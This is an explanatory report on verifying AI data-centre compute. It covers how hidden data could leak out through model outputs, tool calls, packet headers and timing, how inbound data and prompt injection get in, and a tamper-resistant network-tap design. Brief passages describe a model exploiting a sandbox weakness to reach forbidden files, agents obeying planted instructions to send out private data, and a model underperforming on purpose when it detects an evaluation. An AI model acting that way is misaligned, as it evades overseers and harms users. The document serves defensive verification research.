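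The experiment used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, replies of up to 500 tokens, and four models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, an attacker could hide less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum of about 17 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues round the resulting 0.085 bits per token to about 0.1. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, an attacker could in principle copy a one-terabyte model in about a day without the check and would need more than 200 days with it.

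The figure is an upper limit, and reaching it would require knowing exactly which alternatives the verifier accepts. Only about 2% of the tokens in the experiment had a real alternative. Rinberg and colleagues derive a lower bound on leakage of roughly 0.02 bits per token for the case where the receiver cannot learn the seed and the sender has little time to search for convenient replies. They call this a simplification because it treats the tokens with alternatives as independent of one another. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, has since found that an attacker can loosen the main bound.

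The bound also depends on how closely the verifier's equipment resembles the prover's. *DiFR*, which uses almost the same score, found that over 98% of tokens matched when both sides used the same seed, and that there were usually only two or three candidates when they didn't. It could identify a model with heavily compressed weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens, and some became hard to detect when the verifier had to accept several types of chip as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one widely used software library produced differences about as large as those caused by deliberately compressing the model's working memory. A verifier that accepts the library's differences also has to accept the compression, and this wider tolerance leaves more room for hidden data.

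*DiFR* also tests a more sensitive method, in which the prover sends a short fingerprint of the model's internal values. With this method, two tokens were enough to detect the compressed weights. But it cannot detect a hidden message, because a server could write any text, run the correct model over it, and obtain a valid fingerprint. To limit steganography, the verifier has to check how the server chose each token, which requires the seed.

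### From a small fraction to a terabyte

A limit of 0.1 bits per token sounds strict, but large services produce a great many tokens. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 200,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second:

0.1 × 200,000 × 2,000 = 40,000,000 bits per second

At 40 Mbit/s, sending a terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) takes 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. This is a worst case, in which every chip runs at full capacity and the attacker controls every reply.

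The estimate assumes the same leak per token as Rinberg and colleagues' 200-day estimate, but more traffic. The larger data centre produces about 35 trillion tokens a day, which at 17.2 bits each could carry 74 terabytes, compared with the one terabyte a day they assume. Replay limits hidden data to a share of the traffic, so more data can leak as the service grows. The protection therefore weakens, because a larger service does not usually have proportionally larger weights to steal.

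Even if a verifier could replay every finished reply perfectly, a prover could leak a little data through unfinished ones by pretending that a chip failure had cut off a reply at a particular point. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 failures a day among 200,000 chips, based on the failures Meta recorded while training Llama 3. If a reply can have up to 8,000 tokens, the choice of where to stop carries at most 13 bits. This adds up to about 1 kbit a day, which is too little to steal a model's weights but enough for several encryption keys.

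### Can honest runs be made identical?

Cankaya and colleagues consider data hidden in model output to be by far the largest channel that their network-tap design leaves open. The most direct remedy is to remove the rounding differences. The verifier could then accept exactly one token at each position, so the channel's capacity per position would be log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

One way to do this is to use batch-invariant software, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else the chip is processing. Early versions were slow. In one case described in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for reproducible output forced the whole batch to use slower routines, and throughput fell by 56%. By November 2026 most of this slowdown had gone. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast routines are individually consistent, and that the differences arise when the software switches between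 routines as the batch changes. Their system chooses the routine in advance for each kind of workload. On two models with 30 billion and 70 billion parameters, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the reproducible modes built into two popular serving programs.

AI developers have their own reasons to want reproducible output. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant routines that cover the whole model with minimal loss of performance. The company built them to make faults easier to trace and to keep the model's behaviour identical in training and in use. If a treaty required such software, at least one leading developer would already have it.

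The alternative is to leave the prover's software unchanged and reproduce its rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* presents an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and imitates each rounding step of several Nvidia chips. In a test on one block of a 4-billion-parameter model, it predicted 71 million intermediate values without error. A verifier can check the output without owning or trusting the chips that produced it. The paper estimates that the arithmetic alone for 3,200 checks a day, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would occupy about three server processors. Emulation would require at least ten times as many, which is still small compared with the data centre.

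The emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most leading models. However, repeated runs of several such models on real chips gave identical results. The emulator also does not cover training, where routines with truly random order are more common.

Batch-invariant software also removes evidence the verifier could use. With ordinary software, rounding errors depend on the batch size, so they can reveal that a chip was processing requests the prover did not report. The paper therefore suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding depends on the property the verifier wants to check.

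Cankaya and colleagues sketch another option for cases where some rounding differences remain. The chips would send the scores of about 50 candidate tokens to a gateway at the edge of the data centre. The gateway would add enough noise to mask the rounding differences and then pick the token. The round trip would take microseconds, compared with about 30 milliseconds to compute each token.

None of these remedies stops data from leaving in replies that nobody checks. Fifteen arbitrary tokens from Qwen3's vocabulary can encode a 256-bit encryption key. If they were all in one reply, a random sample would almost certainly miss it, although a simple filter on all traffic might detect the gibberish.

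### Looking for a slow leak

Where honest runs still differ, a mismatch in one reply is weak evidence, so a verifier can look for a pattern across many replies. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports at least one mismatched token in 41% to 87% of honest replies, depending on the model. An alarm that reacts to single tokens will therefore either miss a careful attacker or eventually flag an honest service.

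Their test keeps a running score instead. The score starts at 1, and after each reply the test multiplies it by

E = 1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the reply contains a mismatch of at least a certain size and 0 otherwise. The number q is a cautious estimate, from trusted traffic, of how often honest replies contain such a mismatch. The weight λ, which the test sets using only earlier replies, determines how strongly one reply affects the score. In honest traffic, the factor E averages at most 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If an attacker adds mismatches, A equals 1 at a rate above q, and the score tends to rise. The full test averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch, because rounding can easily cause small mismatches but seldom causes large ones.

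The alarm goes off when the average reaches 200. Ville's inequality guarantees that honest traffic has at most a 0.5% chance of setting it off, however long the monitoring continues. Another 0.5% allows for error in the estimates of q, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the software resemble those used for the estimates. A change in any of them may require new estimates.

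Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues ran the test on simulated streams of 250 replies from four models. It raised no false alarms. It caught an attacker who did not know the seeds in every stream, typically after 6 to 14 replies. Against an attacker who knew the seeds, the results depended on the model and the rate of the leak:

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Streams caught within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|
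| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

An attacker can hide data more easily in the output of Qwen3-30B-A3B because its honest output contains more mismatches, including large ones. At 0.03 bits per token, the worst-case data centre of Cankaya and colleagues would take nearly eight days to leak a terabyte, instead of 2.3. A small secret would still leak quickly. The model's replies in the experiment averaged about 280 tokens, so about 30 replies could carry a 256-bit key. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that such low rates may make stealing weights too slow to be worthwhile but do not protect small secrets.

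### What tools add

Even if a verifier has eliminated every rounding difference and can replay each token exactly, data can still leave in what a model sends to its tools. Agents can put data in search queries, forms, emails and uploaded files, and in web addresses, which often include details such as a date or an account number. The choice of calls can also carry information, even if their contents do not. Picking one of 16 tools can express 4 bits, and making ten separate look-ups in a chosen order can express almost 22 bits, since ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders. The timing of calls can carry information too, but a gateway can limit this by releasing traffic on a fixed schedule.

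Exact replay shows that a query followed from the model's inputs, but not that the agent was allowed to send its contents. If the agent booking a train to Vienna in the earlier example had included the user's name and discount card number in its search query, the search engine would have received the user's personal data. The replay would still have matched, because both details were in the model's context and the verifier would have recomputed the same query.

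The entropy bound has the same limitation. H(Y | C) measures how much of the output the verifier cannot predict from the context C. If the model copies a password from the context into a web address, the verifier can predict the address perfectly, so H(Y | C) is zero, but anyone who reads the address learns the password. The bound limits only information from outside the recorded inputs, such as weights that a compromised server hides in an ordinary chatbot's replies.

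Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their scheme offers no defence if a model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour. This exception hardly matters for a chatbot, because a model cannot normally read its own weights. But an agent that can run programs might be able to open the file that contains its weights and upload them. A replay would then reproduce the program, its result and the upload, so the upload would pass the check.

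The scheme also assumes that every message leaving the data centre answers a message that came in. This suits a chatbot, where each reply belongs to a prompt. An agent starts exchanges itself, often many for a single request, and usually with a third party that has no connection to the user. A verifier could still link each call to the request that led to it, but that would not show that the call's contents were justified.

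Data can leak without anyone intending it. Users paste confidential text into prompts, agents open internal documents, and developers put tool passwords in a model's instructions. Any query the model then writes may reveal some of that material. An outsider can also cause a leak by planting instructions in a page that the agent will read (prompt injection). The agent's program may also leak data by adding identifiers to a call or attaching a file, so the verifier has to replay the program as well as the model.

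### Deciding what may leave

Replay tests whether the prover did the work as declared. Baker and colleagues treat whether the work obeyed the rules as a separate question, and what a query may contain mostly falls under that second question. Cankaya considers the secret use of permitted models for forbidden purposes the hardest violation to detect. Using a permitted model to send out forbidden data is a violation of this kind, and a perfect replay does not rule it out.

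The network-tap design of Cankaya and colleagues handles such contents with rules, which could, for example, limit how many chip temperatures, fan speeds or precise timestamps may leave the data centre. A computer can easily enforce a rule on temperature readings because they have a fixed format and a narrow range of sensible values. Rules for search queries are harder to enforce because queries have neither, and many wordings would serve the same purpose.

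*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) shows how hard it is to remove this freedom. In its design, an agent must attach a structured explanation to an action, and a server verifies the explanation. Most of the fields the server enforces accept only category labels, identifiers of limited size, or hashes, and the server rejects raw content. But one field, a short summary of the agent's intention, remains free text. The paper's test looks for fixed markers and would not detect a new way of encoding data, so the design also relies on scanning the text's meaning and limiting the amount of output. Restricted fields can carry some data too, such as almost 20 bits in an identifier with a million permitted values.

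The stricter form of replay required in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* might help. It allows only a computation that complies with an agreed policy to account for an output. The policy could, for example, let the model see only the customer's question when it writes a search query. The verifier would rerun the model on the question alone, and a query influenced by anything else would probably not match the rerun's output.

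This would work for simple look-ups but poorly for much of what people use agents for. An agent that searches for the cause of an error in a company's private software has to read the software first, and a useful query will reveal something about it. So the policy must allow some private information to leave, and replay cannot determine how much is acceptable.

### A worked example

Assume that the agents in a data centre send 1,000 queries a second to outside services, and that each query contains 20 bits which the verifier cannot tell from legitimate content. Twenty bits is slightly less than the information in four random letters and digits. The capacity of this channel is

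1,000 × 20 = 20,000 bits per second

or 20 kbit/s. The table compares it with the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues calculate for ordinary replies.

| Data | Time at 20 kbit/s | Time at 40 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit encryption key | 13 milliseconds | 6 microseconds |
| 1 megabyte, about a long novel in plain text | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 1 gigabyte | 4.6 days | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
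| 1 terabyte of weights | about 13 years | 2.3 days |

At 20 kbit/s, a stolen model would be long out of date before all its weights arrived, but sending the key takes only 13 queries. Reducing the rate a thousandfold would delay the key by less than 13 seconds, so limiting bandwidth protects large files much better than small secrets.

The 13-year estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. With 10,000 queries a second and 200 hidden bits in each, the rate would be 2 Mbit/s and a terabyte would take 46 days. Uploads could raise the rate much further. Rinberg and colleagues mention the standard example of hiding a message in the least significant bits of an image, where changes are invisible to the eye. An uncompressed picture with 10 million colour values could hold 10 million bits this way, as many as 500,000 queries carrying 20 bits each. If the picture was among the agent's recorded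 inputs, replay would use it without checking its contents.

Data gets out only if someone outside can read what the agents send, which is easy for a prover that runs one of the websites they visit. Cankaya and colleagues expect the results of most forbidden work that a prover might hide to be far too large for a very narrow channel. They see the remaining danger in secret computation that needs to send out only a short signal. For example, reporting whether a secret experiment succeeded takes one bit.

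## How can data get in, and why is inbound traffic harder to check?

A verifier can recompute the messages an agent sends out, but not the web pages that come back. Replay therefore offers little protection against infiltration, the unauthorised movement of data or instructions into the data centre. A dishonest prover could use infiltration to supply a secret project, and outsiders can use it against an honest prover by publishing text that makes an agent act against its user.

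### What a prover might bring in

A prover might try to bring in a new model. Suppose it trains a forbidden model on a few undeclared chips and wants to run it on the thousands of chips in its declared data centre. It has to get the weights, which may fill a terabyte, past the network tap.

A change to a model that is already inside takes up much less space than the model itself. In low-rank adaptation, a common way of adjusting a model, developers leave the original weights unchanged and store the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix contains about 67 million numbers. With a rank of 16, the two thin matrices contain 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, 256 times fewer. If the same ratio held throughout a one-terabyte model, the update would take up about 4 GB.

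The prover might also bring in training data. At 17.2 bits per token, a trillion tokens fill about 2 TB, and developers train large models from scratch on many times that. Adjusting an existing model takes far less data. Ten thousand examples of 1,000 tokens each come to about 20 MB.

A written instruction for an undeclared task fits in a kilobyte, and if the software inside already contains 16 possible jobs, four bits are enough to choose one. The answer key for 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each takes 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. A prover might want to send in an answer key if it is allowed to deploy a model only after the model passes an evaluation, as in the earlier example of two governments.

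Once the data is in, a program inside has to extract it, and the prover has to use it without attracting attention. Using a secret model takes chip-hours, which compute accounting may reveal. If the secret model answers customers in place of the declared one, replay will show mismatches. Small items, such as a test answer, largely avoid these problems. Using one takes almost no computation, and if it arrived in a recorded web page, the replay will match.

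### Why replay does not work in this direction

For outgoing traffic, the hidden information in an output Y cannot exceed H(Y | C), the part of Y that the verifier cannot predict from what it knows. The same limit holds for a reply O that arrives from outside:

I(M; O | C) ≤ H(O | C)

The verifier can push H(Y | C) towards zero by recomputing Y, but it cannot recompute O. H(O | C) is roughly the size of the reply after the best compression that the verifier's knowledge allows. Photographs and videos are usually compressed before they arrive, so for a page of mostly pictures, the limit is close to the size of the page.

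The verifier can recompute inbound traffic only if the sender is another monitored data centre, where the traffic can be checked before it leaves. Two declared sites could exchange data this way, but the method doesn't work for data from the open web.

Suspicious content is hard to spot when a verifier doesn't know what a page should contain, because honest content varies widely, even between two visits to the same page. The lowest bits of a photograph's colour values look random because of camera noise, whether or not they contain a message. A shop can list 20 products in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders, so the order alone can carry 61 bits of data.

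Encryption makes inbound traffic even harder to check, because well-encrypted data looks like noise without the key. Most web traffic is encrypted. Cankaya and colleagues would place their device behind the point where the data centre decrypts this traffic. If some traffic stays encrypted beyond that point, the device would fingerprint it in encrypted form, and the prover would keep the keys so that a verification facility could decrypt it later. Neither arrangement helps if a file inside a web page is itself encrypted, or if the page contains a long random-looking string.

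Websites routinely use random-looking strings to identify a visit or a user, so if the verifier demanded an explanation for every such string, even an honest prover could not give one, because it did not write the pages. A dishonest prover could also claim not to know why a website sent a particular string, even if it secretly runs that website. The same answer would be suspicious if the string came from the prover's own model.

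### What the network-tap design leaves open

The device that Cankaya and colleagues describe overwrites the free fields in packet headers, evens out packet timing and fingerprints the contents of both inbound and outbound traffic. But it doesn't limit what the inputs may contain, so covert traffic into the data centre remains unconstrained. They set no limit because, they say, users and developers can write whatever they like, which makes inputs unpredictable.

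They suggest that the device could rewrite prompts and media files while preserving their meaning, which would scramble anything hidden in the exact wording or colour values. They leave this countermeasure to future research because it might make the AI service worse.

How much rewriting degrades the data would depend on the content. Slightly altering the colours of a holiday photograph does no harm. Paraphrasing a contract, a quotation or a computer program could ruin it, and altered software would no longer match its publisher's digital signature. A faithful paraphrase also cannot remove a message carried by the meaning itself, such as an instruction to begin a secret task.

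The design focuses on outgoing traffic because its goal is to stop the results of secret work from leaving. Cankaya and colleagues expect most results to be too large for a very narrow channel. If so, a prover gains little by smuggling in a model whose output it can't get out. They acknowledge that this argument depends on which kinds of secret work would be valuable with only a tiny outgoing signal, and that nobody has yet studied this enough to decide whether inbound traffic needs cleaning too.

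### A worked example

Assume that the agents in a data centre fetch 1,000 pages a second and that the average page, with its pictures and scripts, is 1 MB:

1,000 × 1 MB = 1 GB per second

If a prover could use every byte, a terabyte would arrive in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If it could use only 1% of each page, the rate would be 10 MB per second, and a terabyte would take about 28 hours.

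| What comes in | Size | If the whole page is usable | If 1% is usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to 1,000 test questions | 250 bytes | part of one page | part of one page |
| Examples for adjusting a model | 20 MB | 0.02 seconds | 2 seconds |
| A low-rank update | 4 GB | 4 seconds | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| A full set of weights | 1 TB | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| A trillion tokens of training data | 2 TB | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |

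Even the slower rate (80 Mbit/s) is twice the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues calculate for data hidden in a large service's replies. It is also 4,000 times the 20 kbit/s assumed earlier for data hidden in search queries, mainly because a short query can fetch a large page.

The 1% figure could arise in two ways. A prover might hide a little data in every page. In an uncompressed picture with eight bits per colour value, for example, the lowest bit of each value makes up 12.5% of the file, though the compressed formats common on the web leave less room. Or one page in a hundred might come from a server that the prover controls and consist entirely of smuggled data. The second way requires no skill in hiding messages, but the agents need a plausible reason to visit the site and download large files.

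### Screens and video

A verifier could cap how much data enters, but the cap has to be high enough for legitimate work. It could be very low for text chat, since a 500-word page is about 3 kB.

Some agents instead operate a computer as a person does. They receive a picture of the screen, choose a mouse movement or a key press, and receive another picture showing the result. A picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, takes up 6.2 MB before compression, about 2,000 times as much as the page of text. Even if compression reduces each picture to 500 kB, a task with 100 steps brings in 50 MB.

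Video uses even more data. An ordinary online video stream of 5 Mbit/s delivers 2.25 GB an hour. A thousand agents watching one stream each receive 5 Gbit/s in total, enough to carry a terabyte in 27 minutes. A cap on inbound traffic low enough to keep out a set of weights would therefore make the service impossible to run.

What data comes in depends on where the screen is. If the agent's browser runs inside the data centre, only the web page crosses the perimeter, and the screenshots stay inside. If the agent controls a customer's own computer, every screenshot comes in from outside. A verifier may therefore need different limits for two services that look the same to their users.

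### Prompt injection

An honest prover also has reason to worry about inbound data, above all prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a page, email or file that an agent will read.

The attack is possible because a language model receives all its input as one sequence of text, including the user's request and a stranger's web page. Developers label the parts and train their models to give the user's instructions priority. But this priority is a learned tendency that sometimes fails, whereas a conventional program can strictly separate commands from data.

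In an example from Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, an attacker sends a user an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack succeeds, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing anything about them. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is at risk.

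In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw, which it called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put private data into the address of an image in its answer. Loading the image would send the data to the outsider without a click from the employee. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. The agent did not need a tool for sending messages, because its ordinary reply carried the data, and a network tap would have recorded that reply as an answer to a customer.

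Malicious instructions can arrive through web pages as well as emails. In a post about agents that use a web browser, Anthropic points out that every page, embedded document, advert and script could contain them. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found 15,300 such instructions on 11,700 pages. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, and most were based on a few templates. Not all of them are attempts at theft, since site owners also use them to interfere with automated visitors. Roughly one address in 100,000 contained instructions of this kind. If the agents in the worked example visited addresses at random, they would come across such a page about every 100 seconds.

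### How often the attacks succeed

The security company Gray Swan ran a large public contest in attacking AI agents, together with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each participant could fill in one piece of outside data, such as an email or a comment in a program, and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In most of the 41 scenarios, the attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply to the user.

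Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, participants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. Successes kept rising in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Attackers used one template to tell the agent that it was inside a simulation, and it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

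Dziemian and colleagues consider these rates an upper bound for attacks that have a single turn to work, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to guess both. But a working agent may read thousands of outside texts a day.

By autumn 2026 the newest models resisted almost all of the attacks collected in such contests. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts from Gray Swan's collection succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 1.0% of the time. An attacker that adapts to the model is a harder test. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built such an attacker at Google DeepMind from 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario.

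Kurakin and colleagues tested it on 100 invented scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the agent record a blood pressure reading instead. The researchers chose harmless actions because a model may refuse to do something dangerous even after it has accepted the attacker's instruction, and they wanted to measure only whether it accepted the instruction.

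The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood every attempt in 66% of the scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 10%, and three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in 1% each. Argon withstood the first 150 attempts in every scenario when weaker Gemini models attacked it, but in only 87% of scenarios when the attacker was Argon itself. Better models may therefore improve attacks as well as defences. The tests ran without the external filters that Google uses in its products, so they overstate the danger to customers of those products.

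Anthropic measured the effect of such filters on Fable 5.1. In its coding and computer-use tests, the filter was a probe that inspects each tool result before the model acts on it. The browser test added a second filter, which blocks dangerous actions.

| Setting | Scenarios and attempts | Successful attempts without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 56.87%, in 38 scenarios | 12.80%, in 36 scenarios |
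| Operating a computer by its screen | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07%, in 2 scenarios | 0.07%, in 2 scenarios |
| Using a web browser | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64%, in 10 scenarios | none |

The coding figures come from an attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 scenarios, so it was far better prepared than a stranger would be. A separate safety filter redirected about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack went through that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. But a successful attack affects the user in the same way whichever model handled the request.

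The number of attempts an attacker makes can matter more than the success rate of a single attempt. In February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, reported by the news site VentureBeat, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6%. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance, 200 attempts would have succeeded almost every time, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

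Defences are improving quickly. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 let no attack through in 129 browser scenarios. The same article says OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Both can be true because a test can only include attacks that somebody has already found. Some developers therefore rely on agent designs that keep untrusted text from influencing what the agent decides to do.

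### Would a prover use the same route?

All the attackers in these tests faced models that developers had trained to resist them. A dishonest prover doesn't have to overcome this resistance, because it can train its model to obey a secret phrase or change the agent's program to react to a pattern in an image. A low success rate in an injection test is therefore not evidence that a prover would be unable to control its own agents through web pages.

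The tests show that the route works in principle. Outside text can determine an agent's next action, it can be hidden where no human reader would see it, and the agent's reply may give no sign of this. As explained earlier, a replay would still match.

Injection also gives a cheating prover an excuse. Suppose a verifier finds that an agent sent confidential files to an unknown server after reading instructions on a web page. The prover can say that an outsider tricked its agent, which is plausible because thousands of web pages contain such instructions. The verifier can tell from the record what the page contained and what the agent did, but not who wrote the page or whether the prover knew about it.

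Filters against prompt injection might not catch a prover's signals. An outsider has to write something that the model will understand as an instruction, and a probe can learn to recognise that kind of text. But a prover can program its own software in advance to treat a particular order of products or shade of blue on a web page as "start", and nothing on the page would look like an instruction.

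No experiment described here has measured how much data a prover could bring in under observation. The injection tests counted how often an attacker triggered one action, which does not give an estimate of volume, and none of them included a verifier that recorded the traffic and looked for hidden data. The times in the worked example are calculated from assumed page sizes and an assumed share of usable data.

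### Test answers found online

An agent that can search the web may find test answers there, even if nobody is trying to smuggle them in. Researchers call this search-time contamination. It matters to a verifier that wants to know what a model can do before anyone deploys it.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching and reading many pages. They used six public sets of medical questions, which exam-preparation sites and forums often copy. They mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent that records every search and page it visits. For each page, they measured how much of the question's wording it contained and had another language model judge whether it also gave the answer.

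The agent came across the answers to about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set, but only about 1% in the newer MedXpertQA. These percentages are probably a little low, because on questions that people also checked by hand, the method found 83.3% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

Leaked answers helped the agent, but they raised total scores by only a few points. On MedMCQA, the agent was right 97.5% of the time when a page gave the answer away, compared with 84.4% when its searches had turned up only suspicious addresses. A 13-point gain on a quarter of the questions adds about three points to the total. The largest inflation that Wang and colleagues found was 4%, on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Comparing leaked questions with the others assumes that both were about equally hard, which may not be true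 of questions that many websites have copied. Commercial agents also find leaked answers. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another set, MedQA.

The agents in the study found the answers through ordinary searching, and nobody was trying to cheat, so the 4% figure is weak evidence about a prover that deliberately places answers where its agent will look. Such a prover could aim for either a high or a low score. It would want its model to give the approved answers in a test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, but to do badly in a test of whether it can help design a weapon. A short signal that an evaluation is under way might be enough to make a specially trained model do badly on purpose.

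Wang and colleagues recommend testing agents in a sandbox without web access. However, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns that even in closed systems, the answers may be in the documents that the agent can search. Sandboxes can also leak. Anthropic reports that in one of thousands of trials by an outside partner, Fable 5.1 exploited a weakness in a sandbox and retrieved files that it should not have been able to reach.

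An offline test also measures a different system from the one people will use. On MedXpertQA, Tongyi Deep Research answered 28% of the questions correctly without web search and 41% with it, even though leaked answers were rare in that set. A verifier that forbids searching may therefore seriously underestimate what the agent can do. The verifier could instead allow searching and keep its questions unpublished, but agents with web access tend to type parts of the questions into a search engine. The search engine's operator then has those parts, so the verifier would need new questions for the next test.

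## Can outside responses be recorded and certified?

Even if a verifier cannot recompute a web page, it may be able to record exactly what arrived and obtain proof of which website sent it.

### Recording everything at the perimeter

The most detailed plan for such a record is the Secure Gateway Device, a network tap designed by Cankaya and colleagues. It sits on the only cables that connect the AI chips with the outside world. When an encrypted packet from a website reaches the data centre's router, a gateway decrypts it, the device processes it, and the internal network carries it to the servers. Outgoing packets take the same path in reverse. The design works only if physical monitoring rules out any other connection.

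The device collects a set number of packets, hashes them together without changing them, and sends the hash to the verifier. The prover stores the packets, along with a table of the prompts and replies that each hash covers. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two replies are 120 and 70 tokens long. The first hash then covers all of the longer reply and the first 30 tokens of the shorter one. If the verifier picks that hash, the prover must submit both replies to a sealed facility, which must reproduce all 150 packets exactly. Hashing fewer packets at a time reduces the recomputation for each check but creates more hashes to store.

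Packet headers need different treatment because they contain addresses and technical numbers, some of which the sender can choose freely. For example, a data centre normally picks one of about 28,000 port numbers when it opens a connection, and that choice can encode almost 15 bits. At 1,000 new connections a second, the port numbers could carry about 15 kbit/s of hidden data, three-quarters of the 20 kbit/s assumed earlier for search queries. Recording the port numbers would not help, because any of them could have been chosen without hiding data.

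The device therefore acts as an active warden, rewriting traffic to remove hidden messages. It sets unused padding to zero and replaces port numbers and starting sequence numbers with random values. It keeps a table of these changes so that it can translate replies and keep the connection working.

If one party chose the random values, it could use them to send messages. A fixed rule would make the values predictable, and outsiders could then hijack connections. So each party first commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them bit by bit. The result is random as long as at least one of the two numbers was. The parties prepare these values in advance, so packets don't have to wait for them.

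The pauses between packets could also carry a message, much like Morse code. To prevent this, the device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

### How both sides check the device

A rival state might suspect that any of the device's processors had been sabotaged. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip verification that found no single technique good enough against a highly capable adversary. Their design therefore relies on optical splitters, pieces of glass fibre that divide a light signal into identical copies and contain no electronics that could be sabotaged.

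The verifier computes the hashes on its own processor. A splitter gives the prover a copy of everything this processor sends, so the prover can recompute each hash and confirm that the processor sends nothing else. The processor could still leak customers' data through the timing of its messages, so the hashes pass through a re-timing stage that the prover controls. Another splitter returns the output of that stage to the verifier's processor, which checks that the prover has not altered the hashes. Both parties also check the rewritten packets to confirm that the warden used the agreed random values. Each side has to trust only its own electronics and glass components that both can inspect.

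### What still gets through

The prover can still convey information by varying how many packets it sends. In a 10-millisecond window, a 100 Gbit/s link can carry up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes, so the packet count can encode about 19 bits. This gives 1.9 kbit/s, enough to send a 256-bit key in 0.13 seconds, although a terabyte would take about 130 years.

Packet order can carry much more, because the prover controls all the outgoing connections and can interleave their packets. If 1,000 connections each send one packet in a window, the order of the packets can encode about 8,500 bits, or 850 kbit/s. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the warden fix both the number of packets per connection and the order of the connections. The prover could then signal only by opening and closing connections. They expect this to reduce the channel substantially but give no figure. The remaining channel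 is probably larger for agents than for chatbots, since an agent may open a new connection for every site it visits.

Faked hardware failures add about 1 kbit a day, by the earlier calculation. The verifier can search the record for suspicious failure rates, or the warden can inject artificial failures that look real from outside. But the 1 kbit estimate uses the failure rate of AI chips, and web requests also fail when a site is slow or a connection drops. If there are 1,000 calls a second, 1% of them break off, and the prover can choose which ones, each call carries up to 0.08 bits. That adds up to about 7 million bits a day, more than 5,000 times the figure for chip failures.

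### Storage and readiness

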